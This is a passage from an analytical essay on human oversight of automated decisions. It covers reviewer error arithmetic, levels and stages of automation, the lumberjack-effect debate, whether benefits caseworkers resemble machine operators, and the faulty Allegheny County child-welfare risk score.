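| 10,000 | 1% | 60% | 2% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 238 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 80% | 0.2% | 100 | 20 | about 20 | about 40 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 60% | 2% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 580 |

The reviewer in the top row catches 60% of the machine's errors and accepts 98% of its correct outputs. The review still more than doubles the number of errors, because there are 99 correct outputs for every wrong one and the reviewer overrides 2% of the correct ones. Approving everything unread would leave only 100 errors. To break even at the same catch rate, the reviewer would have to override no more than about 0.6% of the correct outputs. The same reviewer does a lot of good when the machine is wrong 10% of the time. The review reduces errors only if the machine's error rate is above about 3.2%, so a reviewer who was useful can start adding errors when the machine improves.

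The rule treats all errors as equally harmful, but they seldom are. In the top row, the reviewer corrects 60 errors and adds 198, so the review is worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than 3.3 times as much harm as each added one. An agency might reasonably accept the added errors if the machine's errors cut off people's income and the reviewer's errors only caused small overpayments. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time.

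Telling reviewers to be more suspicious will usually raise both h and f, and may make the total worse. To raise h without raising f, reviewers need better evidence of which outputs are wrong, such as a document the computer has not seen or a conversation with the claimant. They also need to know which kinds of case the machine often gets wrong. A machine that is wrong 1% of the time overall might be wrong half the time when a wage record is incomplete. A reviewer who checks those cases closely and generally accepts the rest could do much better than one who checks every case equally.

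The relevant error rate is the one among the cases the reviewer sees. In the benefits example, the computer misjudged only 53 of the 1,000 claims overall, but 49 of the 65 it flagged (75%). At that rate, even a caseworker who decided whether to overturn each flag by tossing a coin would reduce the expected number of wrong decisions among the flagged claims from 49 to about 33, although they would on average approve half of the 16 faulty ones. Tossing a coin over the 935 unflagged claims, of which only four were faulty, would raise the expected number of wrong decisions from four to about 468.

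## Degrees of automation and their costs when automation fails

The harm from a reviewer's lapse depends partly on how much of the work the machine was doing. If a program only fetches documents, the caseworker still has to read them and decide, but if it also writes and sends the decision, perhaps nobody will look at the case. Engineers have been trying to rank these differences on scales since the 1970s, and psychologists have used the scales to study whether people cope worse with a failure when the machine had been doing more.

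### Ten levels of authority

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up the best-known scale while reviewing how people and computers could share the control of underwater vehicles. It has ten levels:

1. The person makes all the decisions and gives the computer a finished plan to carry out.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and recommends one, which the person can ignore.
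4. The computer picks an action, and the person decides whether to take it.
5. The computer picks an action and takes it if the person agrees.
6. The computer picks an action and announces it early enough for the person to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job, and its program determines whether the person hears about it.
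10. The computer also determines whether to do the job in the first place.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the person is a gate at levels 1 to 5 and a switch at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of the action afterwards, if at all. The lower levels therefore differ in who chooses, while the top few differ mainly in what the person finds out. The steps are also unequal. At level 6, unlike level 5, the action goes ahead if the person is away from the desk, whereas moving from level 8 to level 9 changes only the reporting. The numbers rank systems, but a system at level 8 is not twice as automated as one at level 4.

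### Four stages of a task

The ten levels mostly cover choosing an action and taking it, so they are of little use for describing a program that only helps someone see or understand a situation. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a monitor can alert a nurse to an abnormal pulse, a program can combine several readings into a diagnosis, another program can recommend a drug, and a pump can deliver it. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a hospital could automate diagnosis completely and still leave treatment to the doctor.

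Researchers combine the stages and levels into the degree of automation. A system has a higher degree if it works at a higher level within a stage, reaches a later stage, or both. Suppose we score each stage 0 for manual work, 1 for some automation and 2 for a lot. A system that scores 2, 2, 1, 0 has a higher degree than one that scores 2, 1, 0, 0, because it does more of the analysis and also helps choose actions.

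Some pairs of systems can't be ranked by degree of automation. A system that scores 2, 2, 0, 0 does more of the gathering and analysis than one that scores 1, 1, 1, 0, but the second helps choose the action. To rank them, we would have to know how much analysis counts as much as one step of choosing, and nobody has worked that out.

Counting later stages as more automation is also a convention. By this rule, a machine that only carries out orders ranks above one that only makes diagnoses at the same level, although many people would consider diagnosis the more important part of the job.

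### Three office systems

A benefits agency might use three programs. A document sorter reads the incoming post, recognises wage slips and tenancy agreements, and files each one under a claim without asking anyone. A fraud flag compares claims with other records and marks the suspicious ones, but gives no advice on what to do about them. A letter program drafts a letter that reduces a payment, and posts it after five working days unless a caseworker stops it.

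| System | Stages it covers | What is left to the caseworker | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sorter | Gathering, at a high level | Reading the documents and deciding | A wage slip goes into someone else's file |
| Fraud flag | Gathering and analysing | Investigating the claim and deciding | An old address makes a sound claim look suspicious |
| Letter program | All four, with the choice of action at level 6 | Five days in which to stop the letter | A wrong reduction takes effect because nobody opened the file |

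If each program builds on the one above it, the degree of automation rises from top to bottom. But the sorter can't be clearly ranked against a program that suggests decisions using documents the caseworker has sorted by hand, because the sorter has more authority but at an earlier stage.

The fraud flag is hard to classify because its role depends on how the agency uses it. If the agency adds the words "suspend payment" next to high scores, the program now recommends an action, even though it calculates the scores exactly as before. In the earlier example, the computer flagged 65 claims out of 1,000. If the agency pays the other 935 without any human check, the program in effect decides those claims, although it only analyses the flagged ones.

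### What 18 experiments found

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They tested for a trade-off called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate this trade-off in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with a computer that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. The more the computer does, the better the surgeons should perform while it works, and the worse they should perform when it fails.

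Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and then by result, and gave two conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Leaving aside an adjustment for ties, the formula is:

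τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs. If performance goes up with automation in two of them and down in the third, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. It is +1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Onnasch and colleagues averaged the results across experiments:

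| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average tau | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

On average, all four outcomes changed as predicted: more automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with lower awareness and worse performance after a breakdown. The evidence is by far the strongest for the routine benefit. The experiments disagreed a good deal on the other outcomes. For example, workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

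The p values also come from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests they would double, and only the benefit for routine performance would stay below the usual threshold of 0.05. The result for awareness is weaker still because Onnasch and colleagues counted errors of omission and commission as signs of poor awareness, alongside direct measures such as SAGAT. An experiment in which people followed wrong advice could therefore count as evidence of lost awareness even if nobody had asked them what they knew.

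Even if the averages are right, they don't show how much performance fell. A tau of −0.34 measures how consistently performance fell as automation increased, so it does not mean that people performed 34% worse.

### The step from analysis to action

The drawbacks seemed to appear mainly when the automation began to choose actions. Six of the experiments compared systems that chose actions with systems that did not. Their average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation, much as people remember words they came up with better than words they only read.

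For the benefits agency, this would make moving from a fraud flag to a recommendation more dangerous than moving from a simple flag to a more sophisticated one. But the evidence is more limited than a figure of −0.90 suggests, because only two of the six experiments measured how people performed by hand after a breakdown, and both came from a Berlin group that included Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the experiment on coloured boxes, in which students were more aware when the computer selected their options.

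Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment suggested that an intermediate level of automation might be best. Onnasch and colleagues doubted that such an optimum existed, because each increase in automation seemed to bring both a benefit and a cost. They advised designers to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions if it matters how well those people can take over.

### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

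Most of the participants in these experiments were students. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that the results would apply to professionals doing complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they looked separately at the four experiments whose participants were not students. With more automation, airline pilots did better at routine work, air traffic controllers and one group of military personnel did about the same, and another military group did worse. Only the experiment with controllers tested how well participants worked manually after the automation failed, and the degree of automation had no effect on that.

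Jamieson and Skraaning are right that this is little evidence for the trade-off in complex work, but it doesn't count much against the trade-off either. One of the military experiments had only six participants, and the other had three at each level of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of three worked through procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system. Each crew worked once with a manual procedure and three times with a computerised one that did progressively more of the work. In every run a valve failed to close, and the crew had to deal with it. The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the fault. The crews' awareness increased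 with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their main objection is that the valve failed but the computerised procedure did not. The lumberjack effect concerns people who lose automation they have come to rely on, and these crews had it throughout. A procedure that does more of the work might well leave a crew more time to deal with a stuck valve.

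This is convincing for cases where an aid is lost. But supervisors must also handle faults in the process while the automation keeps running, as the crew of the Boeing 747 did when one of its engines gradually failed. The nuclear experiment is relevant to such faults, and it gives no sign that more automation made the crews worse at handling them.

The second objection is to the measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators to judge how important various readings were. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators also answered after each run, when they may already have worked out what had gone wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure by noting that it had detected differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. That is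 some evidence that it measures something real, but not that it measures what operators know at the moment of a failure.

The operators' own ratings did support the lumberjack effect, since they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties when the procedure was more automated. The slides for Jamieson and Skraaning's talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give a p value below 0.01 for this result and 0.05 for the increase in awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings less weight because the crews had not performed worse. People can dislike a system without doing worse with it, but it seems inconsistent to discount the ratings and then rely on a weaker result from an unfamiliar questionnaire.

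Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the fault, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They saw no reason to dismiss null results as uninformative, and suspected that any effect outside the laboratory was trivially small. They may be right about the size of the effect, but an experiment with eight crews cannot easily distinguish a trivial effect from a moderate one.

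Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe two other simulator experiments. In one, at the French electricity company EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or performance during faults. However, most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. In the other, in 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to help when systems failed. The researchers identified 17 probable cases of operators being out of the loop but, after experts examined them, concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. This experiment is closer to the situation that worries Wickens, because operators had to help the automation when it had problems. But the level of automation was always high, so the study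 cannot show whether operators would have done better with less of it.

Later work has not settled the matter. In a lecture at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) applied the idea to a robot arm and to an imperfect computer aid for air traffic controllers. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* returned to computerised procedures but mainly measured workload and trust, which do not directly show how well people would manage if the procedure failed.

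A better test would give professional crews procedures with different degrees of automation and then make the procedure itself fail once, without warning. Each crew would face only one failure, because a crew that had already dealt with one, like the nuclear crews after their first stuck valve, would probably watch for another. The test would therefore need many more than eight crews.

### Are levels any use to designers?

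Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that level scales are a poor guide to design, whether or not the lumberjack effect is real. One of their reasons comes from a 1998 simulator study, for which two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check this classification by measuring how many automatic devices were active in each scenario, how long they were active, and how often operators had to do a device's work by hand. They could justify almost any classification, depending on how they combined these measures.

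According to a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator, several airlines wrote policies that arranged cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy of levels. After some experience they dropped the hierarchy, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately and in different combinations. A pilot using the autopilot with manual throttle is not clearly at a higher or lower level than one using the automatic throttle without the autopilot. The revised policies let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

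Engineers who automate oil drilling had also considered the scales. At a 2014 workshop, one of them asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. This is only an anecdote, but the people there had a practical reason to want such a tool.

The industrial engineer David Kaber, who ran the coloured boxes experiment with Endsley, has defended the levels. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepts that the predictions have been unreliable but thinks that finer scales could improve them, and that designers should keep the levels until they have something better. He also cites a standard that sorts self-driving cars into six levels as evidence that the idea is useful. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the standard is simple partly because it leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. They also complain that a focus on levels distracts designers from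 other questions, such as whether operators should deal with many automatic systems separately or through one that coordinates the rest.

The case against a single number is strong, especially for a cockpit or control room with dozens of automatic functions, but it is weaker against the distinctions behind the number. An agency that buys a letter program gains little from learning that the program is at level 6, but it needs to know whether the letter goes out if the caseworker is off sick. Asking which stages a program covers can also reveal what the agency had overlooked, such as the 935 unflagged claims that nobody reads.

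### Putting a price on failure

An agency choosing between two degrees of automation can compare their expected costs, which means weighting the cost of each outcome by its probability. Suppose it is choosing between the fraud flag and the letter program. With the flag, an ordinary case costs £10, mostly in caseworkers' time, and a case in which the automation fails costs £100. With the letter program, an ordinary case costs only £4, but a failure costs £400, because the claimant may have fallen behind with the rent before anyone notices. If the automation fails in a share p of cases, the average cost per case is:

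Fraud flag: 10 × (1 − p) + 100 × p = 10 + 90p

Letter program: 4 × (1 − p) + 400 × p = 4 + 396p

The two are equal when 306p = 6, or p is about 0.0196, so the letter program is cheaper only if failures are rarer than about 2%.

| Share of cases in which the automation fails | Fraud flag | Letter program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | £10.45 | £5.98 |
| 1% | £10.90 | £7.96 |
| 2% | £11.80 | £11.92 |
| 5% | £14.50 | £23.80 |

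The agency would have to find out for itself how much worse people do after the automation fails, because the meta-analysis used ranks and so did not measure this.

The result also depends heavily on whose costs the agency counts. If it counts only the £150 it spends correcting a wrong letter and ignores the claimant's losses, the letter program looks cheaper until almost 11% of cases fail. If a wrong letter does £1,000 of harm, perhaps because some claimants lose their homes, the threshold drops to about 0.7%.

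The comparison assumes both systems fail equally often, but the letter program does more and so has more ways to go wrong. If the flag fails in 1% of cases, its average cost is £10.90, and the letter program costs less only if it fails in fewer than about 1.7% of cases.

Measuring the failure rate may be harder than estimating the costs, because an agency often learns of a wrong decision only when someone complains. Suppose either system would fail in 4% of cases, but only a quarter of the people affected complain. The agency would put the failure rate at 1% and choose the letter program, expecting it to cost £7.96 per case, compared with £10.90 for the flag. The letter program would actually average £19.84 per case, and the flag £13.60.

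## Whether a reviewing official is like a machine operator

Most of the evidence on complacency, lost awareness and fading skill comes from pilots, plant operators, drivers, doctors and students. Applying it to a caseworker or a police officer means assuming that their work resembles an operator's in the ways that matter. The argument for transferring the findings has four steps:

1. Officials who review a computer's output do supervisory work.
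2. The causes of the operator's losses are present in that work.
3. Officials therefore suffer the same losses.
4. So a nominal human check gives the public less protection than it seems to.

The two jobs are alike in several ways. A caseworker sees a flagged claim mostly through the computer. The computer may be right most of the time, and the caseworker is there partly as a backup for when it is wrong. The agency may also have bought the computer because it expected better decisions than its staff were making. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that in such cases judging a prediction is harder than making one. That is plausible when a score combines hundreds of records in a way nobody can retrace, but less plausible when the mistake is a wage slip in the wrong file.

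### The control problem

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019) give the fullest statement of the argument in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*. The control problem is the tendency of people in charge of a reliable machine to become complacent, rely on it too much, or hesitate to question it. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues see no reason why machine-learning tools should cause less complacency than older automation, so they extend the findings to judges, police officers and child welfare workers. They divide the problem into four:

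- The capacity problem is that the machine works too fast, or in too complex a way, for a person to follow.
- The attentional problem is that people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens.
- The attitudinal problem is that people come to assume the machine is infallible and stop checking.
- The currency problem is that skills fade without use.

The paper concentrates on attitude, which Bainbridge barely discussed. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to competition between tasks, but Zerilli, Knott and colleagues reply that other tasks distract people only if they already believe the machine can be left alone. If divided attention is the cause, an agency should be able to help by reducing caseloads, but a caseworker who wrongly believes the program is infallible could keep believing it with half as many files.

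On this account, the value of human review depends on how reliable the machine is. People stay alert when the machine plainly makes many mistakes, and they can still benefit from it if it draws on data they could not process themselves. If the machine is almost perfect, their complacency does little harm. The danger lies in between, where the machine is good enough to make people complacent but still makes mistakes that matter. For high-stakes decisions, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues generally advise agencies to wait for a machine that is clearly better than a human expert, or to split the decision so that the machine alone handles the parts it does almost perfectly and people handle the rest.

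One example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which received about 2 million injury claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. In 2018 it planned a program that could accept simple claims but not decline any. All other claims would go to staff, so nobody would have to catch wrongful refusals by the program. This design is sensible, but the program could still influence staff decisions. If 96 of every 100 claims deserved acceptance and the program correctly accepted 90, six of the remaining ten would still deserve it. Staff who took a referral as a bad sign might refuse some of those six.

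*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also links over-reliance especially to highly reliable systems, although it describes the research on human oversight as mixed. The first of two difficulties with making reliability the test is that Zerilli, Knott and colleagues treat "near perfect" and "better than human" as the same standard. They cite a program that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, compared with 60% for a group of legal experts. That program was better than the experts but still wrong a quarter of the time. A reviewer would improve its results if the share of its errors they corrected was more than three times the share of its correct predictions they wrongly overturned. Even an expert who was less accurate than the program could do this if they knew something about the case that the program did not.

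The other difficulty is that people respond to the reliability they perceive. After a run of correct suggestions, the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed many wrong ones. A system's poor performance keeps its supervisors alert only if they know about it.

### Five functions and one claim

Suppose a woman claims housing benefit and declares wages of £900 a month from a warehouse. The wage record for March shows £1,700, because her employer paid £800 of arrears in one go. The program treats March as a typical month, gives the claim a score of 0.82, and proposes to cut her benefit. Sheridan's five supervisory functions would divide up roughly like this:

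| Function | The caseworker | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides how to look into this claim | Legislators define who is entitled, and managers choose the score that triggers a review |
| Instruct | Corrects the wage figure, if the form allows it | The vendor writes the rule about typical months, and managers order changes to it |
| Monitor | Reads the score, the reasons and the wage record | Managers or the vendor can track errors across all claims |
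| Intervene | Phones the claimant and rejects the cut | Managers can suspend the program or reopen similar claims |
| Learn | Remembers that arrears can look like a pay rise | Managers can collect appeals, and the vendor can change the rule |

The caseworker can protect this claimant, but the program will make the same mistake with the next person who receives arrears. The official's job is therefore narrower than a pilot's and closer to that of Sheridan and Hennessy's lift operator, who watches and intervenes but plans almost nothing. If anyone does the rest of the supervision, it is the agency and its vendor.

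*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight in a similar way. Front-line staff correct individual outputs in real time, developers and others look for patterns and redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. A front-line reviewer may lack both the information and the authority for the last two jobs.

A Dutch case shows how these jobs can go undone when several organisations share them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) maps the control and feedback around Avola, a program that applies written rules on welfare eligibility. Caseworkers make the final decision, a product owner at the municipality manages the program's development, and an outside company builds it. Senior politicians approve such systems and report to the city council. The municipality's assessment gave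 no error rate, describing errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". De Troya and colleagues infer that staff may handle complaints one at a time and never combine them, in which case nobody would discover a repeated error.

The eight participants came from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups, and none was a caseworker. The study is therefore better evidence of who could correct the program than of how carefully caseworkers check it. It also suggests that the first step of the argument needs qualifying, because officials do only part of a supervisor's work. Even a perfectly alert official cannot do everything an employer expects of a machine operator.

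### Separate cases and more time

A benefit claim doesn't change while a caseworker reads it, whereas an aircraft keeps moving while the pilot works out what is wrong. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over from a failing machine and detecting its errors, and officials mostly do the latter. They seldom need to stabilise anything or regain an understanding of a changing situation, so the problems that Endsley studied should be milder for them. Each file is also separate, so a caseworker who was inattentive on one claim can still read the next one properly.

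Separate cases make repeated faults harder to see, however. If a faulty wage rule affects 200 claims and the agency divides them among 20 caseworkers, each sees about ten, perhaps weeks apart, and may take them for isolated oddities. A plant operator watching one continuous process would be more likely to notice the trend.

Officials may also have time to phone the claimant or ask a colleague, which makes the problem milder still, but how much time they get depends on staffing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

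They didn't seem complacent, but they knew they were there to look for errors, and 20 minutes is too short for people to develop much trust in a system. After a year of similar work, they might start to skim. A police officer with a face-recognition alert may have only seconds before the person walks away, so having more time is a much better reason to doubt that findings about machine operators apply to benefits officials than to doubt that they apply to street police.

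### Missing feedback and disputed answers

Caseworkers are in a worse position than machine operators because they seldom hear about a wrongful refusal unless the claimant appeals. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes how each mistake people notice makes them more likely to reject a machine's output. An official who never hears about the machine's mistakes may therefore trust a bad program as much as a good one.

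The feedback that does arrive may be one-sided. Auditors could return claims that a caseworker wrongly approved, while people who were wrongly refused give up without complaining. The caseworker would then learn to be stricter, even if wrongful refusals were the more common error.

Disagreement over the right answer has a more mixed effect. *AI, Meet Human* reports that human overseers often agree little on the correct answer. Green adds that front-line public servants have to apply the same rules to everyone while also responding to individual circumstances, and that there is no objective formula for balancing the two. Without an agreed answer, officials have less to check the machine against and may defer to it as a result.

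However, the official may contribute something the machine lacks. Bainbridge's "impossible task" poorly describes the work of a caseworker who has just spoken to the claimant and must judge whether an explanation is believable. Some apparent mistakes by officials may also be reasonable disagreements with whoever marked the test. It helps to separate the facts of a claim, such as whether March's wages included arrears, from judgements about it. Researchers can measure missed factual errors much as they would for an operator.

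### Managers, other people's losses and binding rules

Operators have employers too, but an official's manager can discourage overriding the machine, which is a separate problem from inattention. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, mentions Polish managers who discouraged or forbade overrides of a program that sorted jobseekers, and Australian targets that rewarded the number of welfare debt notices over their accuracy. In the Dutch case, a participant from a civil society group suggested that having to justify each departure in writing, under time pressure, might discourage caseworkers from disagreeing with Avola.

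EDPS also describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The participants were not public officials, whose employers may want to save money, avoid complaints or apply the law correctly, but the experiment suggests that someone can pay careful attention to a case without protecting the person it concerns.

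Such pressures weaken the protection without making officials more like operators. A caseworker can notice the arrears, understand what went wrong, and still sign the cut because the manager expects it. More training in spotting errors would not help, because the caseworker has already spotted the error.

A caseworker who misses a fault loses nothing directly, while a pilot who misses one may die in the crash. The caseworker therefore probably has less motive to check, although the difference is one of degree, since a control-room operator may also be far from the people at risk. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises the literature on human control, including Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, for concentrating on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks it matters more whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question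 and reshape it.

This is a fair criticism, and it points to an advantage that officials have over operators, who cannot ask a valve why its reading looks strange. An official can ask the warehouse worker about the £1,700, and she can explain it in one sentence and has every reason to. If the agency asks her before it cuts the benefit, she may catch an error that the program and the caseworker both missed, but much of that advantage is lost if she has to discover the error and appeal afterwards. An ombudsman's researcher in the Dutch workshops noted that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

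Finally, a rule may forbid the official to depart from the output. If the law fixes a payment by formula and the program applies it correctly, a caseworker who pays more out of sympathy is breaking the law. Signing a thousand such outputs in a row therefore does not show complacency. The official's psychological problem is milder because there is less to judge, but the review also protects less because it can only catch wrong facts or a badly coded rule. De Troya and colleagues worry that caseworkers may overlook even these errors if they think of a program as simply implementing the law.

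Where the law gives officials a choice, following a machine's output unthinkingly may be unlawful. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, warn UK public bodies about this, but also recommend barring staff from interfering with a machine's outputs once the work has been divided between them. Public bodies can follow both pieces of advice only if the machine's share of the work includes no choice that the law reserves for an official.

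### Early evidence on officials

Even if the causes are present, they may be too weak to produce the same losses. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and were surprised to find little about automation bias. They found some evidence that officials follow a recommendation when it confirms what they already suspect. They also found that some officials used programs they distrusted, and others didn't use programs they trusted. Both patterns complicate the attitudinal explanation, that people defer because they trust the machine.

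Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, describe what they call the first paper to test automation bias in public administration. In that paper, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three studies in the Netherlands, in which a total of 2,854 participants decided whether a school should renew teachers' contracts. Participants read a written evaluation and a numerical prediction of each teacher's performance. Some believed that an algorithm had produced the number, and others believed that a person had.

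People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert in any of the three studies. In the third, whose participants were civil servants, they were less likely to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the third result to a scandal over the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm in childcare benefits, which had been in the news shortly before. They also suggest that many participants in the other two studies had little experience of capable algorithms, unlike the pilots and doctors in earlier research.

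This counts against the idea that officials defer to any computer from the first day. It is weaker evidence against the control problem, which is supposed to develop as people get used to a reliable machine. The studies also compared two kinds of adviser, so people could have relied too much on both without the studies showing it. In one study, participants relied more on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. Complacency alone cannot explain this, because someone who had merely stopped checking would accept all low scores alike.

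Kazim and Tomlinson conclude that automation bias could arise among officials but that nobody should assume it does. They cite research in which it occurred even when people had only one task, particularly if the output was hard to verify. Hard-to-verify output seems common in casework, whether or not the work resembles a pilot's.

### How much protection a nominal check gives

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 benefit cuts and 50 of them are wrong. Caseworkers catch 60% of the errors in files they read properly, but they have time to read only a third of the files and sign the rest unread. If they pick the files to read at random, they catch about ten of the 50 errors. A claimant who hears that a caseworker reviews every cut would probably expect them to catch more.

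Correcting ten errors is still worthwhile if the caseworkers do not wrongly overturn many sound cuts and the agency gives up nothing else in exchange. Green, who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight, argues that agencies do give something up, because having a reviewer makes a flawed program seem safe to adopt. If the agency skipped testing because caseworkers would be checking, and testing would have removed 20 of the 50 errors, 40 errors remain instead of 30. Green also argues that the arrangement shifts blame from the managers and vendors who chose and built the program to the staff who signed its outputs. The logic is sound, but how often reviewers have these effects depends on what agencies would have done without them, which is hard to observe.

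A review that exists in name only is a weak safeguard, whether or not findings about machine operators apply to officials. A caseworker whose manager forbids overriding the program protects nobody, however alert the caseworker is. Evidence that officials rarely correct a program therefore doesn't show that they have fallen out of the loop.

### Predictions

Researchers can distinguish the operator's problem from pressure within the organisation, because the two explanations predict different results:

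| Test | If officials lapse as operators do | If managers or rules explain the deference |
|---|---|---|
| Ask officials privately about files with known errors | They have not noticed the errors | They noticed, but signed anyway |
| Compare programs with rare and common errors of equal difficulty | They notice a smaller share of the rare ones | They notice about the same share of each |
| Follow officials as they get used to a program that seems reliable | They accept more wrong outputs until they see it fail | Acceptance changes when targets or instructions change |
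| Stop requiring written reasons for overrides | Little changes | Overrides increase |
| Have officials assess the case before they see the output | They notice more errors | They notice about as many as before |

Both explanations could be partly right, and some tests would not separate them. Giving officials fewer cases, for example, would free their attention and also relieve pressure from managers. That test would be better for checking the claim by Zerilli, Knott and colleagues that attitude is the main problem, because officials who simply believe the program is infallible should improve little with a smaller caseload.

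If the transfer argument is right, police officers who act on alerts within seconds should resemble operators more closely than caseworkers who can set a file aside. Caseworkers should also miss more errors in claims the program did not flag than in claims it did, as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not signal. If officials accept wrong outputs mainly when they concern particular ethnic groups, prejudice is a better explanation than complacency.

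How often officials agree with the program reveals very little about how well they review its outputs. If the program is right 97% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 97% of cases, and a reviewer who approved everything without opening a file would agree in 100%. Researchers need to know which outputs were wrong to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. The best evidence against the transfer argument would come from officials who had used a reliable program for years, were free to override it, and still caught its rare errors about as well as people who had assessed the same files without it.

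## Caseworkers and automated decisions on benefits and child welfare

Much of the best evidence on how officials treat a computer's output comes from child protection in the United States. When a teacher, nurse or neighbour reports suspected abuse or neglect, an official decides whether to screen the report in, which sends someone to investigate the family, or to screen it out. In some places the official also sees a risk score calculated from public records about the family. An official who trusts an inaccurate score may leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless investigation.

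### A faulty score in Allegheny County

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing a score from 1 to 20 to the staff who answer its child welfare hotline. Two statistical models estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely someone is to report the child again. Staff see the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the display also labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

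The county later found that a fault had been feeding zeros into the models in place of some facts about families, so some of the scores were wrong, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated each score correctly and compared it with the score on the screen. After excluding reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, they had 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived.

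The tool changed which reports staff investigated, though they did not follow its scores blindly. They still investigated about 45% of reports, probably because the county had a limited number of investigators. Among reports whose correct score earned the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

| Reports after the tool arrived | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports with the mandatory label | 66% |
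| Reports with the label only because of the fault | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 on the screen, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a score of 11 to 15 on the screen | About 30% |

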